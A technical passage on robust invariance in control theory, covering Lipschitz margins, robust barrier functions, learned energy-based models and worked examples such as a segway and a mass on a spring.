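dr/dt ≤ −cr + Lε.

The right-hand side is zero at r = εL/c and negative for larger r, so the ball of radius εL/c around z* is robustly invariant, as is every larger ball around z*. With c = 2, L = 1 and ε = 0.5, εL/c is 0.25.

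For dz/dt = −2z + δ this radius is exact, but it can be larger than necessary for other systems. The system dz/dt = −z − z³ + δ contracts at rate 1, so for ε = 2 the formula gives the interval [−2, 2]. But the smaller interval [−1, 1] is already robustly invariant, because the velocity at z = 1 is −2 + δ, which is never positive, and the same holds in reverse at z = −1. The formula gives a larger interval because c is the slowest convergence rate, which occurs near z = 0, while the cubic term strengthens the pull at the boundary.

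The derivation also fails if trajectories converge only after first moving apart. The system with the term 10z₂ converges exponentially, but it is not contracting in the Euclidean norm, and the unit disc is not invariant. It contracts at rate 0.5 in the norm √(z₁² + 100z₂²), whose balls are ellipses ten times as wide as they are high. L must then be measured in this norm too, where a push in the z₂ direction has ten times the weight.

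Robust invariance does not require contraction. In the example dz/dt = z − z³ + δ with δ = 0, states that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end up 2 apart, yet neither leaves [−1.2, 1.2].

### Reachable sets

Robust invariance requires the reachable set from S to stay inside S for all time, but engineers mostly compute reachable sets only up to a finite time T. For example, *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) studies a "target-avoid" problem, in which the system must be in a target set at time T and avoid an unsafe set until then.

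Like a simulation, such a result does not cover what happens after T. Suppose dz/dt = z + δ with |δ| ≤ 0.01, the state starts in [−0.1, 0.1], and states with |z| > 1 are unsafe. At time t the reachable set is [−a, a], where a = 0.11e^t − 0.01. At T = 2, a is 0.80, so the system passes the test, but a exceeds 1 about 0.2 time units later.

The result also covers only the chosen starting set. Under the system with the term 10z₂, a state starting at (1, 0) moves straight to the origin, so an analysis from that state alone would not show that the unit disc is not invariant.

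If perturbations may vary with time, the union of a starting set's reachable sets over all t ≥ 0 is robustly invariant, even when the starting set is not, because any continuation of a trajectory from the starting set stays in the union. A starting set is therefore safe for all time exactly when some robustly invariant set contains it and lies within the constraint set C.

A finite computation is sometimes enough to establish robust invariance. Jafarpour and colleagues note that combinations of target-avoid problems can do this, and one way is to make the starting set its own target. In the system with the term 10z₂, suppose a perturbation of norm at most 0.02 acts on the velocity. Every trajectory that starts in the unit disc is then within 0.94 of the origin at t = 4. Since it is back in the disc, the same argument applies to the next four units of time, and so on. The states that the system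 can reach from the disc between t = 0 and t = 4 therefore form a robustly invariant set, which extends well beyond the disc.

### Controlled invariance and viability

In all these examples, f already includes the controller. Controlled invariance leaves the control u open and asks whether some choice of u can keep the state in S. A set that is robustly invariant under a particular controller is also controlled invariant, but the converse fails. Consider

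dz/dt = z + u + δ, with |u| ≤ 1 and |δ| ≤ 0.2,

and the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. At the right end, u = −1 gives a velocity of at most 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.3, so some control can keep the state inside. The controller u = −1.5z also succeeds, with a velocity of at most −0.05. But under u = −1.2z the velocity can be +0.1, and the interval is not invariant. Controlled invariance shows that a suitable controller exists, and robust invariance shows that the controller in use is one.

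When perturbations are present, the answer also depends on what the controller knows when it acts. Take the discrete-time system

z_{k+1} = z_k + u_k + δ_k, with |u_k| ≤ 1 and |δ_k| ≤ 0.5.

A controller that measures δ_k before it acts can choose u_k = −δ_k and hold the state at 0. If it measures only z_k, it can choose u_k = −z_k, which makes the next state δ_k and keeps the system in [−0.5, 0.5]. No shorter interval can be guaranteed, because the unknown δ_k makes the next state vary over an interval of length 1. If the controller must fix all its controls in advance, the possible states after k steps span an interval of length k, so no bounded set contains them for all k.

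Papers on robust controlled invariance differ in what information the controller can use. *Optimized Robust Control Invariant Sets for Constrained Linear Discrete-Time Systems* (Raković, Mayne and colleagues, 2005) lets the controller use the current state but not the current perturbation. *On Robust Controlled Invariants for Continuous-time Monotone Systems* (Wafo Wembe and Saoud, 2024) lets the control signal depend only on the starting state, so the controller cannot react to perturbations at all.

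In continuous time, the order in which the control and perturbation are chosen matters most when the two interact. Suppose dz/dt = uδ, where u and δ can each be only −1 or 1. At the right end of an interval, if δ is measured before u is chosen, the controller can set u = −δ and push the state inward. If u is chosen first, δ can take the same sign as u and push the state outward. Robust invariance under a fixed controller always has this second order, because the control is a known function of the state and the definition allows every δ.

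Viability theory describes the same contrast without separating controls from perturbations. It gives each state a set of possible velocities, so many trajectories can start from the same state. A set is viable if at least one trajectory from each of its states stays in it, and strongly invariant if all of them do. For dz/dt = z + δ with |δ| ≤ 0.5, the interval [−0.5, 0.5] is viable, because δ = −z holds any state in it still. It is not strongly invariant, because with δ = 0.5 the trajectory that starts at 0 leaves after about 0.69 units of time. Viability is enough if δ is a control, such as engine thrust, but safety requires strong invariance if δ is a perturbation, such as wind.

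Nagumo's theorem for merely continuous vector fields is a viability result, since it guarantees only that at least one trajectory stays in S. Names in this area can mislead. In *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part I)* (2018), a "robustly weakly" invariant set needs only one suitable trajectory from each state, and that trajectory may depend on a favorable disturbance. The paper's "robust forward invariance" requires all trajectories to stay in the set.

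### The smallest and largest robustly invariant sets

A system can have many robustly invariant sets for the same ε, and the two extremes have different uses. The maximal robustly invariant set is the largest one inside C. The minimal one is the smallest that is closed and non-empty, and it lies inside all other such sets. Consider

dz/dt = −z + z³ + δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.2 and C = [−2, 2].

The interval [−r, r] is robustly invariant if r − r³ ≥ 0.2, which holds for r between about 0.21 and 0.88. From any state more than about 0.88 from the origin, some allowed perturbation drives the system out of C. The maximal robustly invariant set in C is therefore about [−0.88, 0.88], and the minimal one is about [−0.21, 0.21].

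The maximal set contains every safe starting state, so it determines whether a system with uncertain parameters is safe. Engineers want it because it gives the largest region of safe operation (Raković and Fontes, 2017, *Positive Invariance for Linear Sampled-data Systems*). For linear systems in discrete time, it can be computed by starting with C and repeatedly removing states that some perturbation would take outside the remaining set. *On Maximal Robustly Positively Invariant Sets* bounds the number of steps this takes.

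The minimal set shows how precisely the system can settle. In the example, perturbations can keep moving the state back and forth across almost all of [−0.21, 0.21], so no smaller interval is guaranteed to contain it. Raković and colleagues (2005) describe the minimal set as a suitable target for controllers that must bring a disturbed system to rest as quickly as possible.

As ε rises, the minimal set grows and the maximal set shrinks. They meet at r ≈ 0.58 when ε is about 0.385, and for any larger ε no non-empty subset of C is robustly invariant.

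Unlike a maximal robustly invariant set, a minimal one may not exist. For dz/dt = z − z³ + δ with ε = 0.2, the intervals [0.8, 1.2] and [−1.2, −0.8] are both robustly invariant but disjoint, so no non-empty set lies inside both. A stable linear system in discrete time does have a minimal set, and checking whether that set satisfies the constraints is a simple test of a linear controller.

Raković, Mayne and colleagues apply this test to a system with two state variables,

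z₁⁺ = z₁ + z₂ + u + δ₁, z₂⁺ = z₂ + u + δ₂,

where the superscript marks the next state and each perturbation is at most 1 in size. The constraints include z₁ + z₂ ≥ −2.2 and |u| ≤ 2.4. Under the controller u = −(z₁ + z₂), the next state is (δ₁, −z₁ + δ₂), so the minimal set is the box with |z₁| ≤ 1 and |z₂| ≤ 2. At the corner (−1, −2) the sum is −3 and the controller needs u = 3, which violates both constraints. Three other linear controllers fail too, two of them only on the state constraints. But a piecewise linear controller, which Raković and colleagues find by solving a single linear optimisation problem, keeps the state in a set that satisfies every constraint and never needs |u| above 1.975.

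## The boundary condition and the margin it needs

A sublevel set S = {V ≤ c} is robustly invariant if and only if no allowed perturbation can make V rise at any point of its boundary. In symbols,

max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ∇V(z) · f(z, x + δ) ≤ 0 wherever V(z) = c.

This is the tangent-cone test for robust invariance, applied to a sublevel set. As before, it assumes that f is locally Lipschitz and that ∇V is never zero on the boundary. If the inequality fails at even one boundary point, a state starting there leaves S under some constant perturbation δ.

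### The worst perturbation at each boundary point

The maximum over δ can be hard to compute when δ passes through a neural network. It is easy when δ enters linearly, as an outside force does:

f(z, x + δ) = f(z, x) + G(z)δ,

where G(z) is a matrix that may depend on the state. The rate at which V changes is then

∇V · f(z, x) + (Gᵀ∇V) · δ.

Only the second term depends on δ. For any vector a, the largest value of a · δ over all δ with norm at most 1 is the dual norm of a, written ‖a‖_*. The worst perturbation therefore adds ε times the dual norm of Gᵀ∇V, and the exact test becomes

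∇V · f(z, x) + ε‖Gᵀ∇V‖_* ≤ 0 wherever V(z) = c.

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, because the worst δ points along a. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, because the worst δ sets each entry to ε or −ε, matching the sign of that entry of a. For example, if Gᵀ∇V = (3, 4), the worst perturbation adds 5ε under an ℓ2 bound and 7ε under an ℓ∞ bound.

Solving for ε shows how large a perturbation each boundary point can tolerate:

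ε ≤ −∇V · f(z, x) / ‖Gᵀ∇V‖_*.

Where Gᵀ∇V = 0, the perturbation has no effect on V, so the boundary condition holds there for every δ as long as ∇V · f(z, x) ≤ 0. The largest ε for the whole set is the smallest of these ratios over the boundary (strictly, their greatest lower bound).

Take the unit disc, with V = z₁² + z₂² and c = 1, under

dz₁/dt = −z₁, dz₂/dt = −4z₂ + δ.

Here ∇V = (2z₁, 2z₂), and δ affects only z₂, so Gᵀ∇V = 2z₂. On the boundary z₁² = 1 − z₂², which gives ∇V · f(z, x) = −2z₁² − 8z₂² = −2 − 6z₂². The exact test is

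−2 − 6z₂² + 2ε|z₂| ≤ 0, or ε ≤ 1/|z₂| + 3|z₂|.

The right-hand side is smallest at |z₂| = 1/√3, where it equals √12, or about 3.46, so the disc is robustly invariant exactly when ε ≤ √12. With a constant δ = 3.6, for example, the equilibrium is at (0, 0.9), inside the disc, but a trajectory that starts at the boundary point near (0.82, 0.58) leaves the disc before it converges.

### The Lipschitz margin

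Huang and colleagues avoid the search over δ by using two constants: L_V, the Lipschitz constant of V, and L_f, the Lipschitz constant of f in the input. Their Theorem 3 states that S is robustly invariant if

∇V · f(z, x) ≤ −ε L_V L_f wherever V(z) = c.

The margin condition requires V to fall at a rate of at least ε L_V L_f at the unperturbed input x, and it involves f only at that input.

The proof bounds the rate of change of V at a boundary point z under an arbitrary allowed δ:

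∇V · f(z, x + δ)
= ∇V · f(z, x) + ∇V · (f(z, x + δ) − f(z, x))
≤ ∇V · f(z, x) + ‖∇V‖ ‖f(z, x + δ) − f(z, x)‖
≤ ∇V · f(z, x) + L_V ‖f(z, x + δ) − f(z, x)‖
≤ ∇V · f(z, x) + L_V L_f ε
≤ 0.

The equality adds and subtracts the same term. The next line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. L_V can then replace ‖∇V‖ because the slope of V never exceeds its Lipschitz constant, and L_f ε can replace the change in velocity because ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The margin condition makes the result at most zero, so the set is forward invariant by Nagumo's theorem.

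Huang and colleagues make the same argument for the barrier function h = c − V, which has the same Lipschitz constant as V. The last line of their proof contains an undefined quantity, and the argument is correct if that quantity is the margin ε L_V L_f. A positive margin also ensures that the gradient condition holds, as any strict inequality does.

### Where the margin condition loses precision

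Each of the three replacements in the proof can make the bound on ε too small. In the disc example the whole loss comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The gradient has length 2 everywhere on the unit circle, and a perturbation δ changes the velocity by exactly |δ|, so L_V = 2 and L_f = 1 are both exact there. The margin condition is

−2 − 6z₂² ≤ −2ε.

At z₂ = 0 this requires ε ≤ 1, so the condition certifies less than a third of the true value.

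| Boundary point | Rate at which V falls without δ | Most that δ can add | Margin required | Largest ε, exact test | Largest ε, margin condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2ε | no limit | 1 |
| (0.82, 0.58) | 4 | 1.15ε | 2ε | 3.46 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 8 | 2ε | 2ε | 4 | 4 |

At (1, 0) the pull towards the centre is weakest, but δ moves the state along the edge of the disc, so it does not raise V. At (0, 1) δ pushes the state straight outward, but the pull is four times as strong. The margin condition compares the weakest pull with the strongest push, although no boundary point has both.

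Replacing ‖∇V‖ with L_V is costly when the set is elongated. Consider the ellipse z₁² + 100z₂² ≤ 1 under

dz₁/dt = −z₁ + δ₁, dz₂/dt = −10z₂ + δ₂.

This time δ can point in any direction, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is tight. But the gradient has length 2 at (1, 0) and length 20 at (0, 0.1), and the margin condition uses 20 at both points. The condition certifies ε up to 0.1, while the exact limit is about 0.57.

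The constant L_f overstates the effect of large δ when that effect levels off. In dz/dt = −z + tanh(5δ), tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the interval [−1, 1] is robustly invariant for every ε. But near δ = 0 the velocity changes five times as fast as δ, so L_f = 5. With V = z² and L_V = 2, the margin condition certifies invariance only for ε up to 0.2.

### Local bounds and direct checks

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that for general Lyapunov functions and dynamics, Lipschitz bounds are often "either intractable or vacuous". A vacuous bound is so large that no realistic system satisfies the margin condition for a useful ε. For example, if a network has three layers whose weight matrices each have norm 10, multiplying the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 1,000, even if the network never stretches the difference between two inputs that much.

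V may have no global Lipschitz constant. For example, the gradient of V = zᵀPz is 2Pz, which grows without limit. But the proof uses ∇V only on the boundary of S, where its length is at most 2√(cλ), with λ the largest eigenvalue of P. Likewise, L_f has to cover only boundary states and inputs within ε of x.

A tighter method is to fix z and bound ∇V(z) · f(z, x + δ) directly as a function of δ, instead of bounding V and f separately. In the disc example, this function has Lipschitz constant 2|z₂|. Using this constant in place of L_V L_f = 2 restores the exact test, because it accounts for the direction in which δ acts.

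One can also check ∇V · f(z, x + δ) directly over the whole range of perturbed inputs, without Lipschitz constants. Huang and colleagues do this for the segway because its equations of motion are combined with a neural controller and L_f is not easy to estimate. Bound propagation gives them an upper bound on ∇V · f that holds over whole ranges of states and parameters. In training, they require a smaller margin at each point than Theorem 3 does, because the theorem's margin is meant for unperturbed inputs and they train on inputs that are already perturbed.

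For image classification, Huang and colleagues can use Lipschitz constants because they build the network from layers with known constants. Even so, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is lower with Lipschitz bounds (33.46%) than with the bound propagation method CROWN (42.27%). The difference is not due only to image noise, because both methods also have to bound how ∇V · f varies between the sampled boundary points.

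### Robust barrier functions

Engineers who design controllers usually put the margin into the barrier inequality. For perturbations that enter linearly, it becomes

∇h · f(z, x) − ε‖Gᵀ∇h‖_* ≥ −α(h).

With h = c − V, this is the exact test on the boundary, where α(h) = 0. Inside the set, it relaxes the test in the same way as the ordinary barrier inequality. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that, under additional conditions, any continuously differentiable h that describes a robustly controlled invariant set also satisfies a robust barrier inequality. Under those conditions, extending the test to the interior rules out none of these sets.

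If the control has not yet been chosen, each boundary point needs a control that works against the worst δ. *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors* (2023) proves that, under regularity conditions, a boundary test of this kind is necessary and sufficient for robust controlled invariance. The result assumes that the disturbance can react to the current control but the control cannot react to the current disturbance.

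Published versions differ mainly in the perturbations they cover. *Training Neural Network Controllers Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) gives each entry of the disturbance its own interval, so the worst case has every entry at one end of its interval. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) describes the disturbances as the convex hull of finitely many points, the smallest convex set that contains them. A linear function reaches its maximum over such a set at one of those points, so checking those points at each state is enough. In *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021), the worst perturbation depends on the control, and the paper solves for it explicitly before choosing the control.

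A margin of this kind depends on the accuracy of the disturbance bound used to set it. For example, the standard definition in *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2022) includes the largest possible norm of the disturbance, so a designer has to know or guess that value.

If the guess is too low, S may no longer be invariant, but the state need not escape altogether. Suppose that α(h) = kh, that ‖Gᵀ∇h‖_* is at most M, and that the true bound exceeds the assumed one by Δ. If the inequality also holds some way outside S, then

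dh/dt ≥ −kh − ΔM.

The right-hand side is zero at h = −ΔM/k, so the slightly larger set {h ≥ −ΔM/k} is robustly invariant. With k = 2, M = 1 and Δ = 0.3, h can fall no lower than −0.15. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves more generally that, for barriers with no margin, a larger set is asymptotically stable under a small persistent disturbance, and its size grows with the disturbance. Whether leaving S slightly is acceptable depends on what lies just outside it. A car can drift slightly out of its lane without harm unless there is a wall at the edge.

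### A barrier that does not need the bound

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function*, propose a barrier condition that does not contain ε and claim that it guarantees invariance under any bounded disturbance. They require the unperturbed system to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + β(1/h) wherever h > 0,

where α and β are strictly increasing functions that are zero at zero. As the state nears the boundary, 1/h goes to infinity, so the term β(1/h) eventually outweighs any fixed disturbance. (This requires β to grow without limit, which their definition does not state. With β = arctan, the term never exceeds π/2.)

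In the linear case, the right-hand side is −ah + b/h for positive constants a and b. If the disturbance can reduce dh/dt by at most D, then

dh/dt ≥ −ah + b/h − D.

The right-hand side is zero at

h = (√(D² + 4ab) − D) / (2a)

and positive for smaller h. A state that starts further in than this never comes closer to the boundary, and one that starts closer does not approach it any further. Since the formula gives a positive distance for every D, the designer needs to know only that some bound exists. Wang and colleagues simulate a system with a = 1, b = 2 and a disturbance of 3 sin t, for which the closest approach is 0.56. The trajectories stay in the set, while under two older barrier designs they leave it.

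The drawback is that the control input can become large near the boundary. Suppose that dh/dt = u + δ and that the controller applies u = −ah + b/h. At the closest approach h has stopped falling, so u equals D. With a = 1 and b = 2, a disturbance ten times as strong, D = 30, brings the state to within 0.067 of the boundary, where u must be 30. Any controller that held the state there against this disturbance would need the same input. But because u depends only on h, this controller also pushes hard near the boundary when there is no disturbance. At h = 0.01, u is about 200.

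If the actuator cannot push harder than 5, a steady disturbance of 6 drives the state across the boundary, whatever the barrier condition requires. Wang and colleagues' definition for controlled systems places no limit on u. In this example, "any bounded disturbance" therefore means only a disturbance that the actuator can match, and checking this requires an estimate of the disturbance's bound.

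Choosing b also involves a trade-off. Even without disturbances, the controller pushes the state away from the boundary wherever h is below √(b/a), which is 1.41 when a = 1 and b = 2. Reducing b to 0.01 lowers this threshold to 0.1, but a disturbance of strength 3 can bring the state to within 0.0033 of the boundary. If the sensors overestimate h by more than that, the controller pushes too weakly and the state can cross the boundary.

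Wang and colleagues address the infinite term by replacing 1/h with 1/(h + σ), where σ is a small constant. This limits the push at the boundary to b/σ in the linear case. That limit must exceed D, so choosing σ again requires the disturbance bound. Their cruise-control simulation does limit the wheel force to 0.3 times the car's weight, which corresponds to an acceleration of about 2.9 m/s². The disturbance, sin t − 0.5 sin 2t, peaks at about 1.3 m/s², less than half that limit. The new barrier keeps a safe distance in this test, but so does a conventional robust barrier.

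### Reading the bound off a learned energy function

The exact test can also be run in reverse. Instead of choosing ε and looking for an invariant set, one can take a set and compute the largest ε it tolerates. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, train models for which this calculation is simple. They learn the dynamics of a physical system from data in the form

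dz/dt = (J − R)∇H + Gδ,

where H is a learned energy function and δ is the external input. The matrices J, R and G may depend on the state. J satisfies Jᵀ = −J, so it moves the state without changing its energy, because ∇HᵀJ∇H = 0. R is positive semidefinite, so it can only remove energy. The energy therefore changes at the rate

dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H + (Gᵀ∇H) · δ.

With V = H, the exact test compares the energy that the system dissipates with the energy that the input can add. The certified radius is the smallest value on the boundary of

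∇HᵀR∇H / ‖Gᵀ∇H‖_*.

H does not need to be convex and can have several minima. It contains the term ½‖z‖², which outgrows the neural network terms far from the origin, so every sublevel set is bounded. Betteti and colleagues choose a minimum, take a sublevel set that includes it, and certify the connected component containing that minimum.

Betteti and colleagues also derive a bound that is easier to compute. It multiplies the smallest dissipation in the direction of the gradient by the smallest gradient length, then divides by the largest effect of the input in that direction. The disc example fits their model, with H = ½(z₁² + z₂²), J = 0 and R diagonal with entries 1 and 4. The exact radius is again √12. The simpler bound is again 1 because it combines extremes from different boundary points. They warn that replacing the minimum of a ratio with the ratio of separate extremes gives only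 a lower bound.

The radius also depends on the shape of the energy function. If R and G stay the same, halving the gradient cuts the dissipation to a quarter but the effect of the input only to half, so the ratio of dissipation to input effect halves. Sets whose boundary passes near a saddle point of H, where the gradient vanishes, therefore tolerate only very small perturbations. Betteti and colleagues observe this in a model of the Duffing oscillator, whose energy has two wells separated by a saddle. The radius shrinks as the boundary approaches the saddle and grows again once the set includes both wells.

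For this oscillator, Betteti and colleagues report a radius of 0.4, compared with 0.0005 for an earlier network of the same general type, in units of the typical input size in the validation data. For a small-drone model with 12 state variables, the radius is 0.06. Each figure is the minimum over a finite sample of boundary points, so the true minimum may be lower. The researchers describe the normalised radius as an empirical measure for comparing models, not an exact certificate.

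The certificate also applies only to the learned model. The real Duffing oscillator in their experiment follows

dz₁/dt = z₂, dz₂/dt = z₁ − z₁³ − 0.4z₂ + δ.

The real oscillator's physical energy changes at the rate −0.4z₂² + z₂δ, so the ratio is 0.4|z₂|. This ratio goes to zero where the velocity z₂ changes sign, which happens on the boundary of every set around a well. The certified radius of every such set is therefore zero. Near a turning point, a weak force in the direction of motion can always add energy. The learned model has a positive radius only because its energy function or dissipation differs from the physical one. Other sets may still be robustly invariant for the real oscillator, but the learned certificate does not prove that they are.

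Applying the guarantee to the real system requires a bound on the difference between the model's velocity and the true velocity. Betteti and colleagues account for this error by subtracting the most it could add to dH/dt from the dissipation in the numerator. In the disc example, a velocity error of up to 0.5 in any direction reduces the certified radius from 3.46 to 2.45.

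## Why control with wrong parameters calls for robust invariance

Huang and colleagues use a planar segway, which moves only forwards and backwards, as their main test. Its state is the tilt angle, the forward speed and the rate at which the tilt changes. With the control set to zero, a small tilt in the model doubles about every quarter of a second. The controller must handle errors of up to 2% in all eleven constants other than the acceleration of gravity, which they treat as exactly known.

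Huang and colleagues first train the neural controller to imitate a standard linear controller. They then train it jointly with the matrix P in V = zᵀPz, aiming to make the ellipsoid {V ≤ 0.15} robustly invariant. After just under an hour of computing, they prove that the trained controller does this. A segway that starts in the ellipsoid therefore never falls over, whatever values the eleven constants take within their ranges.

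The argument that such a guarantee needs robust invariance has three premises. First, safety means that the state stays in a constraint set C for all time. Second, the true dynamics are dz/dt = f(z, x + δ), where the engineer knows only that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Third, the engineer fixes the controller in advance, so the velocity depends only on the current state and the current perturbation.

### Why safe starting states form an invariant set

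A starting state is safe if no allowed perturbation, constant or varying, ever takes the system out of C. The set S of all safe starting states is the maximal robustly invariant set in C, as the comparison with reachable sets implied. A direct proof shows what this result depends on.

Suppose that some perturbation δ(t) takes the system from a safe state z to an unsafe state z′ at time t₁. Since z′ is unsafe, another perturbation δ′ drives the system from z′ out of C. The perturbation that equals δ until t₁ and δ′ afterwards never exceeds the bound, so it is allowed, and it drives the system from z out of C. This contradicts the assumption that z is safe, so S is robustly invariant.

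S also contains every other robustly invariant subset of C, because every state in such a subset is safe. A starting state therefore has a guarantee exactly when it lies in a robustly invariant subset of C, whatever method the engineer used to establish the guarantee.

Dimitri Bertsekas proved a discrete-time version in 1972, for systems whose controller is still to be chosen. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) restates his result that some control law can keep the system in C forever from at least one starting state if and only if C contains a robustly controlled invariant set. The "if" direction is immediate. For the "only if" direction, suppose that a law keeps every trajectory from one starting state in C, and collect all the states that these trajectories can visit. Each of these states is reached by at least one history,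 and the control that the law applies after that history takes the system to a state in the collection, whatever the perturbation. The collection is therefore robustly controlled invariant.

This argument also holds for control laws that use past information, so a controller with memory still needs an invariant set when perturbations can change at every step. Franco Blanchini's 1999 survey of set invariance in control is a standard reference for such results, and Harapanahalli and Coogan take their boundary test from it.

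The web page *Set Invariance and Constrained Control* states the equivalence in one sentence, for any bounded disturbance. But the proof for a fixed controller joins two perturbations at time t₁, so it needs a perturbation that can change at that time, whereas a wrong mass stays constant.

### Errors that never change

Consider a weight on a spring without friction, with position z₁ and velocity z₂:

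dz₁/dt = z₂, dz₂/dt = −z₁ + δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.1.

The weight starts at rest at 0. If δ is constant, its position is z₁(t) = δ(1 − cos t), which stays between 0 and 2δ. The weight therefore never moves more than 0.2 from its starting point.

Now let δ switch between 0.1 and −0.1. With δ = 0.1, the weight swings out to 0.2 and stops there for an instant. If δ changes to −0.1 at that moment, the weight is 0.3 from its new centre and swings equally far past it, to −0.4. Switching back to 0.1 when it stops there takes it to 0.6, and each further half-swing ends 0.2 farther from zero. Switching δ in this way makes the swings grow from any starting state, so no non-empty bounded set is robustly invariant.

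Suppose C requires |z₁| ≤ 0.25. If δ is constant, starting at rest at 0 is safe, even though C contains no non-empty robustly invariant set. Robust invariance is therefore sufficient but not necessary for safety under constant errors. It is too strict because it requires safety from every state in the set under every δ. Here it requires safety from position 0.2 under δ = −0.1, although a weight that starts at rest at 0 can reach 0.2 only if δ = 0.1.

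Friction reduces the difference between the effects of switching and constant forces but does not eliminate it. With the damping term −0.2z₂, the worst switching force builds up swings approaching 6.4ε, as the earlier spring example showed, while a constant force starting from rest produces a swing of only 1.73ε. With ε = 0.1, the swing from a constant force stays well within the constraint |z₁| ≤ 0.5, but the region defined by this constraint contains no non-empty closed robustly invariant set.

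The segway's eleven constants are also fixed during a run in the definition Huang and colleagues use, so keeping the segway upright from one starting state does not strictly require a robustly invariant set. But Huang and colleagues want every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid to stay in it. The ellipsoid is then both the starting set and the constraint set, so their requirement is robust invariance, even for constant errors.

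This requirement matters in practice because a bump can leave the segway anywhere in the ellipsoid, and its state after the bump is in effect a new starting state. Physical parameters can also change, for example when a rider picks up a bag.

### Parameter-dependent sets and adaptation

If errors are constant, a separate set S_δ for each δ is enough. It is necessary and sufficient that each S_δ lies in C and is invariant under its own δ, and that the starting state lies in all of these sets, since the true δ is unknown.

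In the spring example without friction, the function

V(z, δ) = (z₁ − δ)² + z₂²

stays constant along every trajectory with constant δ. The disc of radius |δ| around (δ, 0) is therefore invariant under δ. All these discs contain the origin and satisfy |z₁| ≤ 0.2, which proves that a weight starting at rest at 0 is safe.

Equivalently, we can treat δ as an additional state variable with dδ/dt = 0 and look for an invariant set in the enlarged space. For the segway, this would raise the number of variables from three to fourteen, and V would have to depend on all of them. The guarantee also fails if the parameters change. In the spring example, a single switch at the wrong moment doubles the largest displacement from 0.2 to 0.4. Slow variation can also break the guarantee. The perturbation δ(t) = 0.01 sin t never changes faster than 0.01 per unit of time, but it oscillates in time with the weight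 and makes the swings grow without limit.

Adaptation drops the premise that the control depends only on the current physical state. An adaptive controller estimates the error from the motion and compensates for it. Take

dz/dt = u + δ,

and compare the fixed controller u = −2z with the adaptive controller

u = −2z − e, where de/dt = z.

Here e is a running estimate of δ. Both systems start at z = 0, and the adaptive one also starts with e = 0. Under a constant δ, the fixed controller's state converges to δ/2. The adaptive controller gives z(t) = δt exp(−t), which peaks at about 0.37δ and then decays to zero.

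If δ can switch, the comparison reverses. The worst switching pattern can push the state to about 0.74ε under the adaptive controller, but no pattern can push it beyond 0.5ε under the fixed one. After a switch, the adaptive controller is still compensating for the old error, so its correction adds to the new error. Adaptation also does not remove the need for a set that is invariant under such perturbations, because the estimate e becomes part of the state and the safety argument applies to the pair (z, e).

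### Why the constraint set is rarely invariant itself

If C were robustly invariant, there would be no need to look for a smaller set. Harapanahalli and Coogan give a simple example in which no controller can make it so. A force u pushes a mass with position z₁ and velocity z₂:

dz₁/dt = z₂, dz₂/dt = u.

Let C be the box |z₁| ≤ 1, |z₂| ≤ 1. At the corner (1, 1), the mass is at the right-hand limit and moving right at speed 1. A force can change its velocity only gradually, so the mass leaves the box whatever u is. The same happens for every box around the origin with positive width and height. Since forces drive most mechanical systems, separate limits on position and speed rarely define an invariant set.

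An invariant set has to leave room for braking. Suppose that |u| ≤ 1 and that an unknown force δ with |δ| ≤ 0.2 also acts on the mass. The controller can then count on a deceleration of only 0.8, so a mass moving right at speed z₂ needs a distance of z₂²/1.6 to stop. At speed 1 this is 0.625. The maximal robustly controlled invariant set in the box therefore contains the states moving right with

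z₁ + z₂²/1.6 ≤ 1,

their mirror images moving left, and the states at rest. It covers about 90% of the box. From the other 10%, the mass can hit the limit even if the controller brakes as hard as possible.

A simple controller and a simple set may secure much less. Harapanahalli and Coogan choose u = −2z₁ − 3z₂ and change to the coordinates

y₁ = 2z₁ + z₂, y₂ = −z₁ − z₂,

in which dy₁/dt = −y₁ and dy₂/dt = −2y₂. Each coordinate shrinks independently of the other, so the box |y₁| ≤ 1/2, |y₂| ≤ 1/2 is invariant. In terms of position and velocity, this box is a slanted parallelogram that allows high speeds only when the mass is moving back towards the centre.

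The parallelogram reaches speeds of 1.5, so it does not fit inside C, but a copy scaled by two-thirds does. An unknown force δ adds δ to dy₁/dt and −δ to dy₂/dt, so the smaller copy is robustly invariant up to ε = 1/3. It covers only 11% of C, even though the controller uses forces of up to 1.67. A set of a different shape might cover more under the same controller. Huang and colleagues similarly learn the matrix P during training so that the ellipsoid can tilt and stretch to suit the dynamics.

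### Computing the maximal set, or showing that none exists

Repeatedly removing unsafe states from C also works for linear systems z_{k+1} = Az_k + Bu_k + δ_k, where the control u_k has not yet been chosen. In the recursion that Trodden and colleagues use, each round shrinks the current set to allow for the perturbation, then enlarges it by what the control can correct. The round keeps only the states in C that A maps into the resulting set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those that some controller can keep in C for at least k steps.

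In one dimension this takes only simple arithmetic. Let

z_{k+1} = 1.2z_k + u_k + δ_k, with |u_k| ≤ 1, |δ_k| ≤ ε and C = [−3, 3].

If the current set is [−r, r] and r is at least ε, the next one is [−r′, r′] with

r′ = (r − ε + 1)/1.2,

or C itself if r′ exceeds 3. For ε = 0.5, the half-widths are 3, 2.92, 2.85 and so on, and they approach 2.5. The maximal set is therefore [−2.5, 2.5].

For ε = 0.9, the half-width falls to 0.84 after eleven rounds. An interval this short cannot contain all the possible next states, because δ alone makes them vary by ±0.9. The twelfth round leaves no states, so no controller can keep the system in C.

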